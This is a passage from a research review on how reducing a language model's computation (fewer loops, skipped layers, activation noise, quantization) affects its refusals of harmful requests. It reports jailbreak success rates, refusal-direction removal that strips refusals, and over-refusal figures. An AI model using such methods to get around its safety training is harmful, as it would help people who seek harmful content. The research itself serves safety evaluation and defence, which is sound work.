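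The table shows the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gave real, on-topic help.

| Loops | Maths accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (normal) | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 0.827 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 85.7% | 7.2% | 0.785 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 0.644 | 20.5% |
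| 1 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 0.133 | 62.2% |

With two loops, the model gave harmful help in 53 of 258 answers, compared with 10 of 260 at full depth. It refused hardly any more harmless prompts than at full depth, so the change resembles a jailbreak. In the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, harmful compliance rose only from 3.5% to 5.4% at two loops, but it reached 34.4% at one.

The answers counted as harmful were not necessarily useful. In one published example, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was asked for instructions on insider trading. Running with one loop, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal and that it should avoid giving instructions, but then listed three generic steps in its reply. The judge counted this as harmful compliance, though a grader who rewards specific detail would have scored it low. The fourth premise requires useful answers, and the figures are weaker evidence of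 that than of failed refusals.

### Checking for broken text

A model with too few loops sometimes writes repetitive text that stays on topic and never refuses, and a guard model can misclassify this text as harmful help. Azizi and colleagues therefore dropped any answer in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. The filter kept 99% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful prompts at two loops, but only 38% (98 answers) at one loop.

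They also measured refusal in four ways:

- letting the model write freely
- cutting its reasoning short and making it answer
- trimming the answers to each prompt to the same length at every depth
- comparing the probability it gave to a fixed complying sentence with the probability it gave to a fixed refusal, without generating any text

The three methods that generate text agreed closely at two or more loops, and all showed a large fall at one. The comparison of probabilities gave weaker support. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking went from four loops to one, the share of harmful prompts on which it gave the complying sentence the higher probability rose from 40.5% to 77.0%, with almost no change on harmless prompts. In Ouro-1.4B, the probabilities shifted towards complying on harmful prompts and slightly away from it on harmless ones, but the share of harmful prompts on which the complying sentence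 had the higher probability fell from 89.5% to 87.0%. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect specific to harmful prompts, so the evidence for that model rests on the judged answers.

Qwen3Guard's labels seem reliable enough for the main comparison. When the researchers scored the same answers with the 8B version of Qwen3Guard, harmful compliance in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking rose from 2.7% at full depth to 16.3% at two loops. These rates are slightly lower than in the main comparison, but the increase is similar. The two guards come from the same family, however, so they may share some errors.

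### Recognition outlasts refusal

To measure harm recognition, Azizi and colleagues fitted a probe to the model's internal state after each loop. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. They compared only the parts above chance:

(0.967 − 0.5) / (0.986 − 0.5) = 0.961.

By this measure, the model kept about 96% of its harm detection with one loop. The table shows the share of each ability that three of the models kept with one loop. The last column is the share of the refusal gap kept minus the share of maths accuracy kept, so a negative number means the model lost more of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy.

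| Model | Harm detection kept | Maths accuracy kept | Refusal gap kept | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.961 | 0.398 | 0.161 | −0.237 (−0.430 to −0.046) |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.954 | 0.553 | 0.359 | −0.194 (−0.406 to 0.017) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.985 | 0.646 | 0.555 | −0.090 (−0.250 to 0.072) |

All three models kept almost all of their harm detection but lost much more of their refusal gap. Refusal also declined more than maths in all three, but the difference is clear only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, because the intervals for the other two include zero. These results fit the variant of the worked example in which refusing takes more capability (threshold s) than answering (threshold a), and answering takes more than recognising the harm (threshold r).

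Over-refusal also narrowed the refusal gap in Ouro-1.4B, accounting for more than half of the fall. At one loop, the model refused 66.4% of harmful prompts, down from 88.7%, and 40.0% of harmless ones, up from 15.0%.

Maths accuracy is also only an indirect measure of the ability to answer harmful requests. Writing a fake customer review, one of the tasks in the test, probably takes less skill than solving a maths problem, so a model could still write one after losing much of its maths ability.

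### Removing and restoring the refusal direction

To find out what turns recognition into refusal, Azizi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the models' internal states at full depth. In Ouro-1.4B, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 95% to 13%, and the refusal gap fell from 0.80 to 0.08. Refusal rates fell much less in the other two models, from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so their refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

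This direction takes several loops to settle. Azizi and colleagues compared the direction after one loop with the direction at full depth using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was 0.41 for Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was also the model that kept most of its refusal gap, but of the two smaller models, the one with the higher similarity did not keep more of its gap.

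The researchers then added the full-depth direction back to models running with one loop. Without it, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 32% of harmful prompts and 49% of harmless ones. Adding it raised those rates to 91% and 69%, which moved the gap (the harmful rate minus the harmless rate) from −0.17 to 0.22. Adding a random direction of the same length brought the gap to −0.05.

In the other two models, the added direction increased refusals of both kinds of prompt by similar amounts, so the gap barely changed. A missing refusal direction therefore explains part of the failure, but restoring it made only one of the three models better at refusing the right prompts.

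### Training can repair some of the loss

Azizi and colleagues tested whether extra safety training can restore selective refusals when Ouro-1.4B runs with less computation. If it can, refusing doesn't always need more computation than a shallow model has. Standard training corrects the output only after the last loop, while their alternative corrects it after a loop picked at random for each training example. Both used the same examples, half harmful prompts paired with refusals and half ordinary tasks. The table compares the models when they run with one loop.

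| Training | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 43.3% |
| Last loop only | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 31.7% |
| Random loops | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 30.0% |

Standard training made the shallow model safe mainly by making it refuse almost everything. Training at random depths gave it a larger refusal gap, although it still refused more than half of the harmless prompts. At two loops the gap was 0.701, close to the 0.737 of the original model at full depth. When the researchers repeated the training, the average gap at one loop over three runs was 0.430, compared with 0.066 for standard training. Training at random depths didn't reduce maths accuracy at full depth in the main run.

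The reduced-capability explanation doesn't easily account for this. At one loop, the retrained model was worse at maths than the original but better at telling which prompts to refuse. The capability needed for refusal therefore depends heavily on training, and the original failure looks a lot like mismatched generalisation. The developers safety-trained the model at four loops, and much of the effect didn't carry over to one or two.

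The results for Huginn-0125 are more mixed. After standard safety training, it complied with 3.1% of harmful prompts at 32 loops and 19.4% at four. Random-depth training kept compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth. But at four loops and above, random-depth training gave a slightly smaller refusal gap than standard training (0.379 compared with 0.453 at four loops), so it did not make Huginn better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones at those depths.

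More computation doesn't always help, either. For each prompt, Azizi and colleagues picked with hindsight the fewest loops at which Ouro-1.4B behaved correctly. This gave a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.5 loops, compared with 0.712 when every prompt got all four. The model must therefore have handled some prompts correctly with fewer loops but wrongly with four, which a single capability threshold can't explain. Choosing with hindsight also includes lucky successes, so nobody could achieve the 0.896 gap in practice.

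### Ordinary models with layers removed

Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model with 28 layers. With only seven layers left, it produced long strings of meaningless word fragments and solved none of the maths problems. Qwen3Guard labelled these outputs as refusals for 95.3% of harmful prompts and 99.4% of harmless ones. The filter missed most of them because they weren't repetitive enough.

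Removing fewer layers gives a fairer comparison. Removing one layer cut maths accuracy from 73.3% to 63.3% but raised harmful compliance only from 8.9% to 9.8%. After losing two layers, the model kept 62.5% of its maths accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also lost more of its maths accuracy than of its refusal gap. Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal is the last ability an ordinary model loses and the first a looped model loses.

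The contrast is probably weaker than that. The refusal gap counts only answers that pass the filter, while maths accuracy counts every answer. With two layers removed, only 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to harmful prompts passed, so the comparison is between the most coherent third of those answers and all of its maths answers. With one layer removed, 98% passed, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.286, which includes zero. It is safer to conclude that these small ordinary models had no clear stage at which they still answered well but had stopped refusing.

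### Skipping layers in a larger model

Experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that an ordinary model can reach such a stage if the damage is gentler. *SafeDepth* examines systems that save computation by choosing which layers to run for each token. One of them, FlexiDepth, can skip layers in the upper half of Llama's 32 layers. The table compares FlexiDepth with the full model. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, and the other test sets were mentioned earlier.

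| Test | Full Llama-3-8B | FlexiDepth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school maths, correct | 70.4% | 65.7% |
| MMLU, correct | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe answers | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| HarmBench, unsafe answers | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, unsafe answers | 9.0% | 55.4% |
| WildJailbreak, unsafe answers | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 4.4% | 12.0% |

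Skipping layers lowered the model's maths score by about five points and had a small effect on its responses to openly harmful requests, but human-written jailbreaks succeeded six times as often. This is close to what the reduced-capability explanation predicts. A small loss of capability should matter little when the harm is obvious and much more when a disguise has already raised r.

The pattern may also arise because FlexiDepth's developers aimed to save computation while preserving answer quality, and the system learned to skip layers that are needed for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. *SafeDepth* tested this by restoring one skipped layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or 20 cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak prompts from 50.0% to 21.9%, but restoring layer 32 made no difference. Each test restored only one layer, so the location of the computation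 mattered more than the amount.

The paper's own system, also called SafeDepth, learns partly from safety feedback which layers to skip. It gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the HarmBench jailbreaks, less than half of FlexiDepth's rate. It also scored about seven points lower on MMLU, so the system that resisted jailbreaks better had lower general capability.

Extra computation reduced unsafe answers most while the model was reading the prompt. When FlexiDepth ran all its skipped layers during reading alone, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 41.7% to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when it ran them only while writing the answer. However, running them during reading alone also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts to 27.6%, and refusals returned to 7.2% only when the model used all its layers in both phases.

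*SafeDepth* also finds that recognition comes before refusal. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had identified them as harmful. The paper doesn't report how many of the 200 received a harmful answer in total, so the share of failures that involved recognised harm is unknown.

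Later layers can then determine whether the model refuses. In one example, the layer-16 probe strongly indicated harm in a request for a fake news report, and the model refused. When the researchers skipped layer 21, the model wrote the report. Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in only six cases and left the refusal in place in 170.

### Adding noise to the activations

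A third way to degrade a model is to add random noise to its computation. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the activations of every layer each time a model processed text. A larger σ meant more noise. They gave the models openly harmful instructions and had Llama Guard 2 judge the answers. The table shows the average over 12 trials at the noise level that produced the most harmful answers.

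| Model | Harmful answers without noise | Highest rate with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% |

Shahani and Scheutz looked for noise levels that changed the harmful rate but left the text readable. Their results show that such levels exist for most of these models, as the reduced-capability explanation requires. Because of how the levels were chosen, the results don't show that noise usually has this effect. In Qwen2 7B, the harmful rate rose to 26% and then fell to 19% as the noise increased further, perhaps because the model was becoming too incoherent to give a harmful answer.

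Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. As the noise increased, it went from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output, without producing harmful answers in between. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for harmlessness built refusal more deeply into the model. But Qwen2.5 was also pretrained on more than twice as much data as Qwen2 and has a revised architecture, so comparing the two models can't isolate the cause.

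Llama Guard 2 may have labelled some incoherent answers as harmful, although the researchers also checked responses by hand. They didn't test harmless prompts, so the noise could have increased over-refusal as well.

They also claim that reasoning remains largely intact under noise, but they tested this on a different model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The noise levels overlap with those used on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, so the results can be roughly compared. The maths score is the average number of problems solved out of 15 from the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition.

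| Noise (σ) | Harmful answers, Llama-3.1 8B | AIME problems solved, DeepSeek-trained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.007 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 0.008 | 8.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.009 | 21.6% | 1.4 |

The maths score had more than halved before the rate of harmful answers rose noticeably. If the two versions of Llama respond similarly to noise, the noise reduced capability, and it impaired difficult reasoning before it impaired refusal. The comparison is loose because an AIME solution can run to thousands of tokens, so small errors have much more room to build up than in a short harmful answer.

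### Does a degraded model comply by default?

The fifth premise, that a model complies when it fails to classify a request, is only partly true. In most of these experiments, mildly degraded models became more compliant with harmful requests. But some, including Ouro-1.4B with one loop and Llama under FlexiDepth, also refused harmless requests more often. Degradation can make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more inclined to comply.

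Severely degraded models don't really refuse or comply, and their scores depend on how the judge treats broken text. Qwen3Guard labelled gibberish from the shortened Qwen model as refusals. *SafeDepth* used a different judge, WildGuard, on a version of Llama with eight of its 32 layers removed. This model solved 2% of the maths problems, and about 98% of its answers to WildJailbreak prompts got stuck in repetition. WildGuard still labelled 73% of its answers to StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe and 77% of its answers to the harmless XSTest prompts as refusals. Neither figure is good evidence of what the model does by default.

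Developers can also train a model to refuse by default when it is degraded. After standard safety training, Ouro-1.4B with one loop refused 98% of harmful prompts and 87% of harmless ones, compared with 66% and 40% for the original model. Compliance in degraded models is therefore a common result of current training methods, but it isn't inevitable.

### From degraded models to jailbreaks

Azizi and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on the looped models. When they cut Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from four loops to two, its harmful compliance on plain requests rose only from 8% to 9%. Under a jailbreak that discourages the usual refusal phrases, compliance rose from 11% to 26%. A role-play jailbreak already worked 72% of the time with four loops, and this rate rose only to 78% with two.

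As with FlexiDepth, reduced computation made some jailbreaks much more effective even when the model still refused plain requests. Competing objectives could also explain this, because an instruction that conflicts with refusing should override refusal more often if the refusal step is already weak. The result therefore does not show that jailbreaks themselves reduce capability.

Removing computation also differs from adding a difficult prompt. A model given a jailbreak prompt still runs all its layers on every token, with no noise added to its activations, as it did during safety training. Degraded models may fail partly because they are running in a way that training never covered, as the repair of Ouro suggests.

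The models were also small. The looped ones have 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters, the layer-skipping experiments mainly used an 8B model, and the noise experiments used models of up to 27B. The looped models give the clearest evidence that refusal can fail while recognition still works, but their architecture is unusual, and small ordinary models with layers removed did not show the same pattern. Quantization allows a broader test because developers routinely use it on ordinary models of many sizes.

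## Does compressing a model weaken its refusals?

Compression weakens the refusals of some models, strengthens those of others and leaves many unchanged. A model's scores for capability or text quality don't reliably show which has happened. Researchers find almost no net change in refusals when each weight is stored in 8 bits, but sometimes find large changes, in either direction, at 4 bits or fewer.

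The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which saves memory by storing the weights at lower numerical precision. The original weights typically take 16 bits each, while a 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values, with the spacing between values set separately for each small group of weights. If a group's weights run from −0.75 to 0.75, the values are 0.1 apart, so rounding moves no weight by more than 0.05. Removing another bit roughly doubles the largest possible error. The copy still runs every layer, and its rounding error is the same for every prompt, unlike the random noise that Shahani and Scheutz added to activations. If refusing takes more capability than answering, refusals should fail before test scores drop far.

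*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reported that compression can make a model either less or more inclined to refuse, according to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026). Moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness.

### Good text, fewer refusals

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests, using 45 compressed copies of six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Eleven copies use AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The others use GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, at precisions from about 8 bits down to 2.

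Kadadekar looked for copies whose text quality fell by at most 2 points but whose refusals of openly harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine met both conditions, and seven of them used AWQ or GPTQ. BERTScore, the quality score in the table, measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer.

| Model | Compression | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
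| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Quality scores couldn't predict refusals across models. Kadadekar paired several measures of quality with several measures of safety, and each of the 36 pairs had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them. Using its labels didn't change the verdict on any of the nine copies.

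These results are good evidence that developers can't skip safety tests, but weaker evidence about whether models lose their refusals before their capability. The models appeared to lose their refusals first, but the capability score measured resemblance to a reference answer, which is a poor measure of capability. Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher after compression, and rounding its weights is very unlikely to have made it more capable.

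*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) included tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows its results for Qwen3-4B with two kinds of 4-bit compression, a simple one (INT4) and AWQ.

| Test | 16-bit original | INT4 | AWQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge), correct | 71.6% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), correct | 51.5% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
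| Explicit instructions followed | 83.3% | 82.3% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary user requests fulfilled | 66.0% | 57.7% | 62.3% |
| Deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.7% | 53.7% | 45.3% |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 19.0% | 11.0% |

INT4 weakened the model's safeguards, but it also lowered scores by 4 points on MMLU and 8 on ordinary user requests. Agnihotri and colleagues stress that truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA, held steady. Unsafe answers rose by 13 out of 300 prompts, which could be chance. The rise in deceptive answers is larger and harder to attribute to chance. Many of the deception requests are morally ambiguous, and the researchers suggest that compression harms subtle judgements more than obvious ones. Under AWQ, the model followed fewer instructions but also fulfilled fewer unsafe requests.

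Under INT4, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost much more on tests that required written answers, although its scores on several multiple-choice tests changed by only a few points. Its score fell from 41.5% to 9.2% on a coding test and from 42.6% to 23.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. According to the judge, it fulfilled 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its answers to those requests were badly repetitive, compared with 3% before compression. In one published example, the model was asked for an insult and got stuck repeating the word "insinuating". Some of the apparent rise in compliance is probably broken text that the judge counted as compliance.

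### A larger model that keeps refusing

In *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the much larger Qwen3.6-27B refused as often after compression as before, though its test scores fell slightly. Ferrara measured the average bits per weight in each file because the names of compressed models can be misleading. The "2-bit" copy, for example, averages 2.79 bits per weight, since it keeps some parts at higher precision.

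| Bits per weight | 16.0 | 5.24 | 2.79 | 1.13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU), correct | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Grade-school maths, correct | 98.7% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 96.7% |

When compressed to about one bit, the model kept 98% of its refusal gap and about 90% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU-Redux, so compression weakened its refusals less than its knowledge.

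The one-bit model, though, is a separate build designed for low precision throughout rather than a rounded copy of the original, and its developers may have done something that preserved its refusals. The 2.79-bit copy gives a cleaner comparison, but it lost so little accuracy that it provides little evidence about which ability fails first. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, also kept refusing about 96% of harmful requests at 2.2 bits per weight, and its test scores were still between 96% and 98%.

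Ferrara explains the stability of refusals by how wide a margin they have. Suppose that a model prefers refusing to complying by a margin m, and that rounding shifts this preference by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The chance that rounding turns the refusal into compliance is

Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Removing a bit doubles σ. If m is 6σ at some precision, the refusal is practically certain to survive. With one bit fewer, the chance of losing it is still only 0.1%, but with two bits fewer it is 7%. A closer decision, with m equal to 1.5σ, has a 7% chance of changing from the start and a 23% chance after the loss of one bit.

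Safety training directly reinforces refusals of openly harmful requests, so their margins should be wide. Ferrara contrasts these refusals with stereotypes in open-ended answers, which training targets less directly. An independent judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of the 27B model's open-ended answers at each of the three compressed levels, even though the model passed the standard checks. The judges disagreed about whether compression made the stereotyping worse.

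On this account, a refusal can fail because rounding changes a close decision, even if the model could still work out that the request was harmful. Refusals of disguised requests should be more vulnerable than refusals of open ones, because their margins are probably narrower. The evidence is mixed. Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) summarises work by Razan and Shivam (2026), who found that compression breaks the refusals that were weakest to begin with. But when Kaya compared plain harmful requests with reworded ones in three small models, the rewording didn't clearly change the effect of compression. The estimates were uncertain by roughly 4 to 7 points in either direction.

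### Rounding error compared with other errors of the same size

Kaya's main experiment tests whether compression changes refusals by damaging the model in general or through the particular way it rounds the weights. Kaya first looked for 4-bit copies whose behaviour had clearly changed and found two, which had changed in opposite directions.

Qwen2.5-3B became less safe after compression in a test where Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. The original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. In a test of 400 jailbreak prompts without supplied opening words, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after compression. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so at least part of the change was a greater tendency to refuse prompts in that style,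 whether or not they were harmful. A third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either test.

Kaya then made altered versions of the two models that had changed. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the compressed weights are W + E. One version, W − E, reverses the sign of the error. Others have half or twice the error, or random errors of the same size. As a rough measure of lost capability, Kaya calculated how much less probability each version assigned to the original model's answers to harmless prompts. In the table, a higher loss means more damage, and the row for random errors averages six versions of each model.

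| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies (points) | Qwen2.5-3B, loss | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful compliance (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Random errors, average | +0.4 | 0.164 | −1.1 | 0.066 |

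Random errors damaged capability at least as much as rounding did, so they should have had a similar effect if a general loss of capability had caused the changes. On average, they had almost no effect. Reversed rounding errors did comparable damage but seem to have moved behaviour in the opposite direction. Neither of these opposite shifts is statistically clear on its own, but each result differs clearly from that of real rounding. In Llama, applying half the rounding error produced more than half the full effect on compliance but barely changed the capability measure.

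This is strong evidence against the idea that refusals changed in these two models because the models became generally weaker. Reduced capability could still explain the change in a narrower sense, since Kaya's measure might miss the loss of some specific ability that refusal needs. The average effect of the random errors is also uncertain, because they changed compliance in Llama by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points and six versions are too few to estimate the average precisely.

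If the pattern of the error matters more than its size, a different way of rounding should be able to protect safety with little loss of capability. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report such a result in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. Before quantizing a model, their method adjusts it to stay close to the safety-trained version and away from the version without that training. A 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B made this way scored 60.1 on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, compared with 57.5 for a similar method that doesn't push the model away from the version without safety training. The two scored almost the same on MMLU (62.7% and 62.8%). The safety test measures whether a model knows the safe answer, not whether it refuses, so this shows only that a compressed model can lose safety knowledge separately from general capability.

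### Harm signals in compressed models

The simplest form of the reduced-capability explanation predicts that a compressed model will refuse less often because it no longer recognises harm. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested recognition with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's activations make more likely in its later output. They counted how many of the lens's top 100 words at each layer, just before the model began its answer, concerned refusal, risk or illegality. They calculated how well this count separated 313 harmful prompts from 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words.

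| Model | AUC, 16-bit | AUC, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit | Refusals, 16-bit | Refusals, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% | 38.3% | 40.3% |

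Compressing the models to 8 bits hardly changed the harm signal in any of them. At 4 bits, the signal stayed almost the same in the three larger models and weakened moderately in the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. The weaker signal didn't lead to more harmful answers, so any loss of recognition was apparently too small to matter for these prompts.

Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the main danger of compression is a greater readiness to comply. In the three Qwen models in the table, words associated with helping became more prominent on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, after compression. This internal change did not visibly affect behaviour, since none of the six models in the full study gave more harmful answers at 4 bits.

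The word count also can't fully separate harm recognition from the refusal step, because it includes words about both danger and refusing. In a version of Qwen3-4B from which developers had removed the refusal direction, the AUC was only 0.593 even before compression. Prosvirnin and colleagues take this to mean the model had largely lost its ability to recognise danger. It could also mean the model was no longer preparing to refuse.

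The refusal direction poorly predicts how a compressed model will behave. Kadadekar found that the direction in every AWQ and GPTQ copy tested had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, including in copies that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that rounding moved activations along this direction roughly as expected in both models whose behaviour had changed, but similar movements occurred in other versions that behaved normally.

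### Why the studies disagree

Compressing the same model can give opposite results in different studies. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests of that model, AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ lowered its rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5 points. Qwen3-1.7B gave many more unsafe answers at 4 bits in tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, but slightly fewer in tests by Prosvirnin and colleagues.

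The compression method accounts for some of this. The most popular 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models and produced no clear shift in either model Kaya tried it on. Q4_K_M stores slightly more bits per weight than AWQ, but that can't be the whole reason, because a different format with the same 5 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B less safe in Kaya's test. Even two AWQ copies of one model can differ, because the result depends on the sample text and software used to make them.

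The results also depend on the prompts. Kadadekar tested Llama 3.2 3B on openly harmful requests, while Kaya's comparison of compression methods used jailbreaks. Compression made Qwen2.5-3B less safe when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, but not when the model wrote the whole reply.

The choice of judge can change both the measured effect of compression and how safe the original model appears. Compression raised the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B by 6.2 points according to an automated judge, but by 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) according to Kaya's own labels of the same replies. Kaya and the judge often disagreed about replies that began to comply but were cut off by the length limit. For the original Qwen3-4B, Agnihotri and colleagues reported 14.7% unsafe answers with one judge, and 35.9% with another judge on a larger set of prompts from the same benchmark.

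In small studies, ordinary variation can also look like an effect of compression. Kaya's 8-bit copies received a different label from the original on 3–10% of prompts, but the changes largely cancelled out. With random sampling, which chatbots normally use, two runs of the same original model received different labels on 15–19% of prompts. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence of an effect from compression unless the overall rate changes too.

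Model size probably matters, since small models have generally lost more under compression. But the larger models also differ from the small ones in developer, training and compression method, so the studies can't show how much of their stability comes from size.

### Which fails first, refusal or capability?

No single order holds for all compressed models. Each observed pattern implies something different about the thresholds in the worked example, where *r* is the capability needed to recognise harm, *s* to refuse, and *a* to answer usefully.

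| What happens under compression | Example | What it would mean if lost capability were the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals fall first | Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ or GPTQ | Refusing or recognising harm needs more capability than answering (s or r is above a) |
| Both fall together | Qwen3-1.7B with INT4 | The thresholds are close, so few harmful answers are useful |
| Refusals last longer | Qwen3.6-27B at about one bit | Refusing an open request needs less capability than answering hard questions (s and r are below a) |
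| Refusals increase | Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks, with Kaya's standard 4-bit rounding | A weakened model doesn't always comply by default |

Only the first pattern directly supports the explanation, and it is also the one that Azizi and colleagues found most clearly in a looped model. The evidence for it in compressed models, however, comes mostly from those with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and from scores for text quality rather than problem-solving. Kaya's experiments are another reason for caution, because they show that a small change to particular weights can shift refusals without much general damage. Some of the copies that lost their refusals may have undergone that kind of change.

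A jailbreak doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't directly cause this kind of failure. Compression would support the reduced-capability explanation only if many different errors in the weights, all of the same size, reduced refusals while the model could still solve hard problems. Kaya compared such errors in two models, and refusals didn't fall consistently.

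## Does a model still recognise the harm when a jailbreak succeeds?

A model often still recognises the harm, but this depends on the kind of jailbreak. When role play or an optimised string makes a small open model comply, the model's activations usually still represent the request as harmful. When persuasion or rewriting succeeds, this signal is often weak or absent. A strong signal is evidence against failed recognition, but a weak one could mean either that the prompt overloaded the model or that it misled a model capable of recognising the harm.

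Most of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, since researchers need access to the activations.

### Measuring harm and refusal separately

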